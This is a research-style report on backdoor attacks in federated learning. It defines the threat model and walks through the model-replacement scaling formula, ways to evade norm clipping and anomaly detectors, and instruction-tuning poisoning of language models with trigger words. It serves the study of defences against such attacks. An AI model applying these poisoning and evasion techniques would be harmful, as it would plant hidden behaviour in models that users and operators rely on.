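# Backdoor attacks on federated learning through model poisoning: the threat model and the formal definitions of backdoor types

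## Federated learning and the idea of a backdoor

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is private.

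Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Hospitals have used it to train models on medical records, and banks to train fraud detectors, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, say there are usually 2 to 100 clients when the clients are institutions, and up to ten billion when they are phones and other small devices.

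In federated learning, the server accepts changes from clients whose data and training it cannot observe. A malicious client can therefore send a change that implants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) demonstrated such attacks in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and named them model poisoning. A year later, Helen Möllering's master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, gave what it described as the first formal definitions of all the backdoor types proposed until then.

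### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The global model $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$. If the model is a neural network, $G^t$ is a list of parameters, the numbers that determine the output for every input. Most research on federated backdoors still uses federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, to compute $G^{t+1}$ from $G^t$.

The server picks a random subset of the clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them $G^t$. Each selected client then trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on that batch would change if each parameter changed slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this batch after batch, often passing through its whole dataset several times. The result is client $i$'s local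 model, $L_i$. The client then sends its update, $L_i - G^t$, to the server.

The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. If client $i$ has $n_i$ training examples, the new global model is

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \eta \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,(L_i - G^t).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the global learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the model in one round. With $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted average of the local models. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If a parameter is 2.0 in $G^t$ and the clients' updates to it are +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, the weighted average of the updates is 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.14, and the parameter moves to 2.14. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a simpler version in which every selected client has the same weight.

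McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often does not give a useful network. When they trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, the average performed badly. But when both networks started from the same point, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because all selected clients start each round from $G^t$.

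Clients train locally to reduce communication with the server. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds of federated averaging. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needed 99,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and in a federated setting each step would have required an exchange with the server. Local training also reduces oversight, since the server receives only the result of many local steps, not the steps themselves.

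Real deployments are large. Daly and colleagues report training a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 8.5 million devices contributed in total, roughly a quarter of those available. A single phone therefore supplies only a tiny part of each average it joins, and most phones rarely or never take part.

### Clients with different data

Standard theory for distributed training assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each machine holds a random sample from the same pool. Federated data are non-IID because what one person types or photographs does not represent the whole population. Clients also differ in how much data they hold. McMahan and colleagues call this "unbalanced" data and treat it as a separate property, while Abad and colleagues use "non-IID" for differences in both kind and amount.

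McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and distributed them so that most of the 100 clients held only two different digits. Training on a client that has only 3s and 8s shifts the model towards recognising those digits, and only the averaging corrects for this. With one choice of training settings, the model needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 rounds when the same images were shuffled evenly among the clients. For a more natural case, they made each speaking role in Shakespeare a client, which gave 1,146 clients, some with a great many lines and others with only a few. Training was faster on this uneven split than on an evenly shuffled version. The researchers guessed that the few roles with a lot of text made long local training worthwhile.

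As a result, honest updates differ greatly from one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server must be ready to accept local models that are inaccurate and far from the global model, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### What the server cannot see

The server never receives the training data. In many systems it does not see individual updates either, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) gives the example of a next-word predictor. For each word in its vocabulary, such a network commonly has at least one parameter that changes only if that word occurs in the training text. Anyone who reads a phone's update can list the words its owner has recently typed by checking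 which of these parameters changed.

Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each client hides its update with random masks that cancel in the sum. Say clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: A and B on 4, A and C on 7, B and C on 2. In each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it. A sends 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, B sends 5 − 4 + 2 = 3, and C sends 9 − 7 − 2 = 0. The server adds these up and gets 17, which is also 3 + 5 + 9. The real protocol masks every entry of the update and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that each masked value on its own looks uniformly random. Further steps let the server remove the masks left over when clients drop out, and the protocol still works if up to a third of the clients do.

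Secure aggregation protects clients from the server but does not protect the model from malicious clients. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol and that only the server may misbehave. No step in the protocol checks that a masked update came from genuine training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that under secure aggregation a server can neither detect that a sum includes a malicious update nor find out who sent it. The server can still examine the sum and test the new global model on any data it has.

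Some systems hide less. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system of the time, in which secure aggregation was optional. Some of the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of clients, which limited each secure sum to hundreds of devices, so the server added up the sums from many groups. Daly and colleagues describe Google's newest design, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and training runs inside protected server hardware that the operator cannot inspect. A malicious client in this design can falsify only its data.

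### Green cars and birds

An attacker might want an image classifier for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cars and birds, to label green cars as birds. The attacker also wants the classifier to keep labelling red, white and blue cars as cars, and to do as well as before on ships, dogs and real birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues devised this example and carried out the attack using the 30 pictures of green cars they found in the dataset. Möllering reused the example.

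Researchers judge such an attack by two measures, both of which the attacker wants to be high. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. A model that labels 27 out of 30 green cars as birds has a backdoor accuracy of 90%. Many papers call backdoor accuracy the attack success rate, including *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026).

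The two aims hardly conflict, because green cars are rare. In CIFAR-10, 30 of the 60,000 pictures show green cars, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pictures would include about five, and misclassifying all five would lower main-task accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little for a routine accuracy check to detect.

The notation below largely follows Möllering's, with some symbols shortened.

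| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | the true labelling; $f(x)$ is the correct label of input $x$ | "car" for every picture of a car |
| $f_\theta$ | the clean model, with parameters $\theta$ | labels green cars as cars, apart from ordinary errors |
| $f^*$ | the backdoored model | labels green cars as birds and other cars as cars |
| $G^t$ | the global model in round $t$ | the classifier that the server sends out in that round |
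| $L_i$ | client $i$'s model after local training | one phone's version of the classifier |
| $D_{adv}$ | the attacker's chosen inputs with their true labels | pictures of green cars, each paired with "car" |
| $y_t$ | the target label | "bird" |

The $t$ in $y_t$ stands for "target", not the round number, as it does in $G^t$. The attack succeeds when the global model behaves like $f^*$.

### Other ways to make a model fail

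Some attackers only want to ruin the model. Möllering uses handwritten digits to illustrate the difference between untargeted attacks, which make the model read 7s as any other digit, and targeted attacks, which make it read them as 1s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack that leaves users without a dependable service an availability breakdown. A backdoor is an integrity violation, because the service keeps working but gives some answers that the attacker chose. Anyone with a test set can also detect an attack that lowers overall accuracy, so the green-car attacker needs main-task accuracy to stay the same.

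Adversarial examples are closer to backdoors, because they too can produce one particular wrong answer. The attacker leaves the trained model $f_\theta$ unchanged and alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gives the wrong label. To get green cars classified as birds, the attacker has to alter each picture before it reaches the classifier. The backdoored model $f^*$ makes the same mistake on unaltered pictures, including ones taken by strangers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that adversarial examples exploit a model's existing boundaries between classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries. They imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to deface hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor would affect every car running the model with no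 further work.

Some backdoors require a change to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels stamped onto the picture. Vassilev and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as an attack that adds a pattern to both training and test samples, which requires control over both. By that definition the green-car classifier has no backdoor, because the attacker adds nothing to the test pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count it as a backdoor, and consider backdoors that need no added pattern strictly more powerful than those that do.

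## What the attacker controls, knows and wants

An attacker who wants green cars labelled as birds joins the training as one or more clients. In Möllering's threat model, the attacker controls up to $m$ of the $K$ clients, with $m$ much smaller than $K$. Later researchers mostly keep this outline but disagree on how large $m$ may be, what the attacker knows and how often the malicious clients take part. In *BackFed*, a test suite for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that these choices vary too much for published attacks to be compared fairly.

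### Control

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the attacker full control of one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses these clients' training data and training procedure, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The attacker can also alter the trained parameters before a client sends them, so the update can in effect be any list of numbers of the right length. These tactics can change from round to round. Möllering gives the attacker the same powers and notes that a malicious client may train honestly in some rounds to escape detection.

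The attacker cannot influence how the server randomly selects clients or averages their updates, and does not control the honest clients, which follow the prescribed training. In classic data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker controls a sizeable share of the training data but not the training itself.

Researchers who simulate an attack also choose the honest clients' settings, which affect the result. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger so that honest training does not erase the backdoor. In the published set-up, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it constant at 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, while main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. In their tests of four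 recent attacks, raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy by 4 percentage points for A3FL and by 32 to 52 points for the other three. A rate of 0.2 gave much of the protection, with main-task accuracy about as good as at 0.05. Some of the reported strength of these attacks therefore comes from settings that a real attacker would not control.

### Knowledge

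A client must receive the global model $G^t$ to train it, so the attacker knows $G^t$ whenever the server selects a malicious client. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) adds that a phone usually makes predictions with a different model from the one in training. The attacker therefore cannot learn $G^t$ by querying the app and has to break into the device to read it.

Researchers make different assumptions about whether the attacker also knows how the server combines and screens updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume it does, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Dao and colleagues assume it does not, as do Lachnit and Karame, although their attacker does know the honest clients' training settings because the server broadcasts them. Assuming the attacker has this knowledge of the server suits tests of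 a defence, since a defence that stops a well-informed attacker should also stop one who knows less. A test of an attack is more convincing when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

The strongest attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues list can read every client's data, but they consider this impractical in deployed systems. An attacker without such access can still estimate the honest clients' updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that honest updates largely cancel one another once the global model is close to convergence, so the attacker can treat their sum as roughly zero. The attacker can also compute honest updates on the compromised clients' data and use their average and spread to estimate those of the other clients' updates. The attacker may also not know the number of clients or the global learning rate $\eta$, both of which determine how much to enlarge a malicious update.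 According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker can then enlarge the update a little more each round and measure backdoor accuracy on the resulting global model.

The attacker also needs examples of the backdoor, along with ordinary examples of the main task so that the model keeps its normal accuracy. A compromised phone supplies some ordinary examples, but a fake client has none. The DarkFed attack uses synthetic training data instead.

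### Participation

A single-shot attack needs one malicious client in one round. Other attacks need malicious clients in many rounds. To simulate this, researchers either fix a pool of malicious clients and let the server select clients at random, or put a malicious client into the selection on a schedule, such as every round or every tenth round. Of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame compared, eight used a pool and seven used a schedule. The pools held between 1% and 30% of all clients, and the attacks lasted from one round to all of training.

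An attacker who controls few clients can be stronger than they look if a malicious client takes part in every round. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies a single malicious client. In the version that Lachnit and Karame list, all ten clients trained in every round, so the attacker supplied a tenth of every average. Other researchers simulate 1,000 clients, select ten per round and make sure that one of the ten is always malicious. Under random selection, an attacker would need to control about 100 of the 1,000 clients to have one selected per round on average.

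If a share $\epsilon$ of the clients is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients at random, a round contains $\epsilon n$ malicious clients on average. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) used this relation in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* to compare scheduled attacks with attacks under random selection. Of their 3,383 clients, 113 were malicious, and the server selected 30 per round, so a round had one malicious client on average. Under random selection, about 36% of rounds still had none. Scheduled attacks did slightly better than random ones, but the two behaved similarly.

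Guaranteed participation matters more when the attacker controls only one client among many. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023), an ordinary client backdoor worked when the clients were institutions but failed when they were devices that the server selected only occasionally.

### Four objectives

Möllering lists what the attacker wants from the global model:

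1. high backdoor accuracy, so that the chosen inputs receive the target label $y_t$;
2. high main-task accuracy;
3. imperceptibility, so that neither the honest clients nor the server notice the attack;
4. high durability, so that later honest updates do not erase the backdoor.

Many researchers use only the two accuracies. Lachnit and Karame write the attacker's goal as a constrained optimisation. In the notation of this report, with $A$ for main-task accuracy, it is

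$$\max \ \text{backdoor accuracy of } f^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(f_\theta) - A(f^*) \le \epsilon_{adv}.$$

The attacker gets as much backdoor accuracy as possible while main-task accuracy drops by no more than $\epsilon_{adv}$, say one percentage point.

Möllering agrees that an attacker needs high main-task accuracy to stay unnoticed, but argues that it may not be sufficient. Accuracy is an average over all test inputs, so it can hide changes in particular kinds of error. Suppose a test set of 10,000 pictures includes 1,000 cars, and the clean model mislabels 45 of them, five as each of the other nine classes. If the backdoor makes the model label five more green cars as birds, accuracy barely changes, but the number of cars labelled as birds doubles from five to ten. Checking errors class by class might catch this, and Möllering's own defence includes such a check. The defender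 can also examine the model's internal activations or, without secure aggregation, the individual updates. An update many times larger than the others could reveal an attacker even if the submitted model has perfect main-task accuracy.

Not every paper separates the two objectives. *FAROS* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines stealthiness as main-task performance indistinguishable from an honest model's. By that definition, a backdoor that a class-by-class check exposes at once would still be stealthy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues are closer to Möllering, because their attacker trains for accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, and adds a separate penalty for anything the server's anomaly detector would flag.

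Durability is an objective because honest clients keep training the model after the attack. How long the backdoor must last depends on the attacker's purpose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues want it to last for many rounds, but they count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for at least one round. Similarly, a security hole is dangerous even if someone later patches it.

Möllering derives the requirements for a defence by negating these objectives. Backdoor accuracy should stay low, the server should detect a poisoned aggregate, and any backdoor should fade quickly. Main-task accuracy is the exception, since attacker and defender both want it high. A defence must also keep the data on the clients, work with secure aggregation, and add little computation or communication. Secure aggregation rules out any defence that inspects individual updates. Dao and colleagues drop this requirement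 and let the server see every update, but they assume it has no clean test data, whereas Möllering's server has a test set.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker can change only a client's training data, and the client's software trains on it as usual. Model poisoning also requires control of the training or of the update. Sun et al. and Shejwalkar et al. both distinguish the two attacks in this way, by what the attacker can do.

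Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because a data poisoner can send only updates that some set of training examples would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is 1 when $x$ is larger and 0 when $y$ is larger, so no choice of data can make it 5, but a model poisoner can write 5 into the update. A model poisoner can also do everything a data poisoner can, by changing only the training data.

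Model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, treating each user as one client. Model poisoning reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight malicious clients, whereas data poisoning needed 400. With one malicious client in a single round, model poisoning raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, while data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor. Data poisoning also failed in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, even when the attacker had about as many mislabelled examples as each client had training examples.

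Abad and colleagues offer a different test for backdoors. They call a backdoor data poisoning if the attacker alters only the dataset, "i.e., a Backdoor without Boosting", and model poisoning if the attacker boosts the update, meaning multiplies it by a factor so that it survives the averaging. This test does not clearly classify a client that changes its training objective to make its update resemble an honest one, then sends the update without boosting it, because the client has altered more than the dataset. By capability this is model poisoning, and Abad and colleagues themselves mention changed learning rates and arbitrary updates when they describe model poisoning in general. Dao and colleagues also classify attacks that change local training as model poisoning, including Chameleon, which trains part of the network with a different loss function.

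In federated averaging, a client can also gain weight by lying about how many examples it holds. If nine honest clients report 100 examples each and a malicious client claims 10,000, the malicious client gets 92% of the weight without enlarging its update. Dao and colleagues give every client the same weight for this reason. A test based on boosting would miss this attack, unless "boosting" covers anything that raises a client's share of the average. Under the capability test, the attack is clearly model poisoning, because the attacker has interfered with what the client sends and not just with its data.

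Capability is also the more useful criterion because a system's designer can use it to identify what to protect. In Google's newest design, a malicious phone can falsify only its data, so phones can no longer carry out model poisoning.

### When honest clients have the right labels

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the training pictures of green cars to the attacker, so no honest client could train the model to classify green cars correctly. They say the attack does not require this, but the model loses the backdoor faster if honest clients have similar pictures. Sun and colleagues instead let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the backdoor task.

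The experiments used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that records who wrote each one. Each of the 3,383 writers became a client with about 100 images, so the data was naturally non-IID. The attacker picked certain writers and tried to make the model classify their 7s as 1s, while other writers' 7s could still be classified correctly. The main experiments targeted 30 writers, who had about 300 images of 7s in total.

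Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients. Sun and colleagues compared shares of 3.3% (113 clients) and 0.33% (11 clients) and concluded that the attack becomes less effective below 1%. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn more exceptions without damaging its main task, and to honest clients having more correct examples with which to repair it. The experiment changes both factors at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the honest examples.

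A simple defence then stopped the attack. In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update $u$ whose length exceeds a limit $M$:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u \rVert_2 / M)}.$$

The length $\lVert u \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With $M = 3$, the server halves an update of length 6 and leaves one of length 2 unchanged. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 hardly affected them. The attacker had to multiply the update by about 30 to offset the averaging over 30 clients, so to stay under the limit, the whole backdoor had to fit into a change of length 0.1 before the multiplication.

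Sun and colleagues let the attacker know the limit $M$ and control one client in every round. A limit of 3 still defeated the backdoor with almost no loss on the main task. A limit of 5 did not defeat it, but adding a little random noise at the server helped. They note that a cleverer attacker might make better use of the permitted length, for example by spreading the attack over several rounds. Secure aggregation also makes the limit harder to enforce, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot measure the length of each one. Clients would have to prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are short enough, and in 2019 doing so efficiently was an open research problem.

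### How many clients an attacker could control

Researchers have tested attacks with up to 25% malicious clients and defences with up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, calculate that an attacker with 25% of the clients of Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion installations, would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.01% of clients a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which does not require breaking into the device. They base these limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on measurements of real attacks.

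Their argument is based on cost. The attacker would have to buy each phone for about $25 and then gain full control of its software. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would mean 100,000 phones, at a cost of $2.5 million. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of hacked phones, but would have to hide it from antivirus software and Android's own checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with such a network could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control a larger share of phones, but could probably control the server too, which the usual threat model excludes.

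Even an attacker with only 0.01% of the devices can take part often. The Japanese keyboard model that Daly and colleagues describe had roughly 34 million available phones and used 6,500 in each round. An attacker with 0.01% of them, or 3,400 phones, would have had at least one phone in about half the rounds if selection was uniform. But each phone's update would have been one of 6,500, so it would have needed an enormous boost to make a difference.

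It is less clear whether 0.01% is enough for a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that federated learning is highly robust at realistic shares of malicious clients, but they studied attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs, whereas a backdoor has to change the answers to only a few. The eight malicious Reddit users made up 0.01% of the clients and achieved 50% backdoor accuracy with no defence. Sun and colleagues saw their attack weaken at shares much larger than 0.01%, on a task where honest clients had the right labels. These results suggest that 0.01% can be enough for a rare input and an unprotected server, but they give little reason to expect the same for common inputs or a server that clips updates.

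*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement over what share of clients an attacker controls to there being two kinds of malicious client. Compromised clients are real devices that the attacker has taken over, and researchers who study them usually assume they make up less than 1% of all clients. Fake clients are accounts or simulated devices that the attacker has created, and researchers who study them assume more than 10%. Large, well-protected systems such as Google's keyboard can keep fake clients out, but systems with weak registration may not be able to. The threat model in *CARVY-FL* (2026), a defence against scaled backdoors, allows for both kinds.

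Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a mixed attack in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to generate synthetic data for many fake ones. They assumed that a hacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and a server that takes the median of the updates, compromised clients alone cut accuracy to 10.6% for $20,000, fake clients alone cut it to 32.8% for $251, and five compromised clients plus 244 fake ones cut it to 11.5% for $500. These attacks were untargeted and the prices are assumptions, but the comparison shows that a large share of malicious clients can be cheap if the server does not check who joins.

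When the clients are institutions, a single malicious hospital among ten makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this is unlikely because such clients sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. Their argument concerns how often attacks would happen and doesn't address how much damage a malicious institution could do.

Recent defence papers still allow for very large shares of malicious clients. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and *FedSurrogate* (2026) require only that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) sets the limit at $m \le \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, which allows nine malicious clients out of 20, and its experiments go up to eight. These shares are not estimates of what happens in practice. Many defences look for updates that differ from the majority, so they work only if most clients are honest, and their designers test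 them close to that limit.

*FAROS* requires an honest majority among the clients selected in each round, which is stricter than requiring one among all clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, honest clients lack a majority in about 36% of rounds.

### Poisoned data without malicious clients

All these assumptions place the attacker inside some of the clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies an attack with no malicious clients. Instruction tuning trains a language model further, on examples of requests and good answers, so that it learns to follow instructions. In the federated version, organisations tune a model together without sharing their examples. Many of those examples come from users, crowd workers or public datasets, and an attacker can plant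 poisoned examples in these sources for no more than $100, according to work that Zhao and colleagues cite. The organisations unknowingly collect the poisoned examples, and every client and the server then follow the protocol honestly.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten clients, two open language models of about seven billion parameters and two sets of trivia questions. The trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly" in some runs and a meaningless string such as "cf" or "tq" in others. Poisoning 2% of every client's data produced backdoor accuracy above 70%. From 6% upwards, backdoor accuracy levelled off near 95%, and at 10% it ranged from 93% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly.

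Poisoning was less effective when the poisoned data was concentrated in a few clients. When only one of the ten clients had poisoned data, at a rate of 10%, backdoor accuracy stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, those four clients bring the poisoned share of the total to 4%, yet poisoning 2% of every client's data worked better. Averaging dilutes a single client's poisoned update, but when every client has poisoned data, all the updates are pushed in the same direction.

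The usual defences failed for a related reason. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept backdoor accuracy near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Above half, both failed because poisoned updates had become the norm. In Möllering's terms, $m$ was zero throughout, so the honest-majority condition held, but these defences work only when most clients have clean data.

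In *ProtegoFed* (2026), Zhao and colleagues call this attacker a malicious user, as opposed to a malicious client. The malicious user supplies data but has no control over how anyone processes it or trains on it. They also saw backdoor behaviour begin at about 2% poison and become pronounced at around 10%. Because the updates show so little sign of the attack, their defence filters the data instead. Each client looks for training examples whose gradients form a separate cluster. The server then compares summaries of the clusters from all clients, because one client may have too few examples to tell the clusters apart. An earlier filter, designed for data in one place, found only 49% of the poisoned examples in one test when each client ran it alone, and backdoor accuracy remained at 86%. *ProtegoFed* found 92% to 100% of them and reduced backdoor accuracy to almost zero. The method relies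 on clients that want to clean their data, so it does not protect against a malicious client. Zhao and colleagues combine it with a separate defence against malicious clients.

Both papers concern a small number of organisations, and their main experiments spread similar data evenly among them. A poisoned share of 2% is also high if the clients draw on many unrelated sources, but it is more plausible if they all download the same public dataset, because the attacker then has to poison only that dataset.

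## How a poisoned update implants a backdoor

### Dilution by averaging

A data poisoner who targets green cars adds pictures of them labelled "bird" to a client's ordinary training pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. In their version, every batch contains both mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures, so that the local model learns to tell green cars from other cars. The client may also train for longer than usual to fit the backdoor more closely. Its local model then has the backdoor, but the global model hardly changes, because the server combines the update with many honest ones:

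$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \in S_t} (L_i - G^t).$$

Here $n$ is the number of all clients, including those that the server did not select in this round, so $\eta$ is on a different scale than in the earlier formula for federated averaging. If the server selects ten of 100 clients, $\eta = 1$ moves the global model by only a tenth of the average update. With $\eta = 10$, the average of the ten local models replaces the global model.

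Suppose a parameter is 0 in the global model and 1 in the attacker's backdoored model. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the malicious update of 1 moves the global parameter to 0.01. If the attacker controlled one client in every round and the honest clients did not change this parameter, each round would close 1% of the remaining gap. The parameter would take 69 rounds to exceed 0.5.

Honest clients may also pull the parameter back. Suppose each round includes nine honest clients whose data is best fit by 0, and every client trains the parameter all the way to the value that fits its own data. The global parameter then settles at 0.1, where the attacker's update of +0.9 balances nine honest updates of −0.1. A larger $\eta$ brings the parameter there sooner but doesn't change where it settles.

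Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that the global model quickly lost the backdoor, and that poisoning was very slow even when the server selected the attacker often. The naive approach does work immediately in an older form of distributed training, in which the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model.

### Model replacement

To overcome the dilution, the attacker can enlarge the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how large it has to be for the next global model to equal a backdoored model $X$ of the attacker's choice. They call this attack "model replacement".

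Let $L_a$ be the model that the attacker submits, and let $H$ be the sum of the honest clients' updates in that round. The attacker wants $G^{t+1} = X$, so the server's formula becomes

$$X = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\,\big[(L_a - G^t) + H\big].$$

Solving for $L_a$ gives

$$L_a = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) - H.$$

The attacker knows $G^t$ and $X$ but not $H$. If the honest updates nearly cancel one another, $H$ is close to zero and the attacker can leave it out:

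$$L_a \approx G^t + \gamma\,(X - G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}.$$

The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$, subtracts the global model from it, and multiplies the difference by $\gamma$. The server then divides by the same factor when it averages the updates.

Substituting this submission into the server's formula shows how far the result is from $X$:

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\,H.$$

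The error equals the step that the honest clients' updates would have produced on their own. The individual honest updates can be large, as they often are with non-IID data, as long as they point in different directions.

Clients' updates cancel each other out more late in training. At first, the model learns the same things from every client's data, such as frequent words or common shapes in images, so the updates point the same way and add up to a large step. Near convergence, the model has already learned what the clients have in common, so each update mostly reflects peculiarities of one client's data, which differ from client to client. A server keeps training a deployed model on new data, so an attacker who misses the first chance will usually get another when the model is close to convergence.

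Replacement also discards nearly everything the honest clients contributed in that round. The new global model is only as good at the main task as $X$ is, so the attacker starts training $X$ from $G^t$, which already performs well.

Sun and colleagues adapted the factor to a server that gives more weight to clients with more data. With full averaging ($\eta = 1$), the factor is $N/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of examples client $a$ holds and $N$ is the total across all the selected clients. A client with 100 of 1,000 examples has to multiply its update by 10, while one with 600 has to multiply it by only 1.67. If the server selects several malicious clients in the same round, they can divide the enlarged update among themselves.

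### The calculation for one parameter

The table applies these formulas to one parameter, with $n = 100$, $G^t = 0$ and $X = 1$. The server selects ten clients, one of which is malicious.

| Case | $\eta$ | Attacker's update | Sum of honest updates | New global value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Scaled by 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Unscaled | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scaled by 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
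| Scaled, honest updates differ | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Scaled, honest updates agree | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.45 |
| Scaled, server caps updates at 2 | 1 | 100, cut to 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Scaled, server caps updates at 2 | 10 | 10, cut to 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

With $\eta = 10$, each selected client has a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth, so a factor of 10 is enough. Scaling by 100 would push the parameter to 10, far past the target, while scaling by 5 would move it only part of the way, to 0.5.

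In the two rows with non-zero honest sums, the individual honest updates are similar in size. In the first, four clients send +0.5, four send −0.5 and one sends +0.1, so the updates nearly cancel. In the second, all nine send +0.5, as they might early in training, and the parameter ends at 1.45. With $\eta = 1$, the same nine updates would move it only to 1.045, because a low $\eta$ shrinks the honest clients' step while the attacker compensates with a larger $\gamma$.

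A cap on the size of updates removes most of the gain from scaling. If the attacker controls a client in each round and the honest updates keep cancelling out, it needs five capped rounds to move the parameter to 1 with $\eta = 10$, and 50 with $\eta = 1$. If honest clients move the parameter back, it may never reach 1. Norm clipping caps the length of the whole update, so it shrinks every parameter's change by the same factor.

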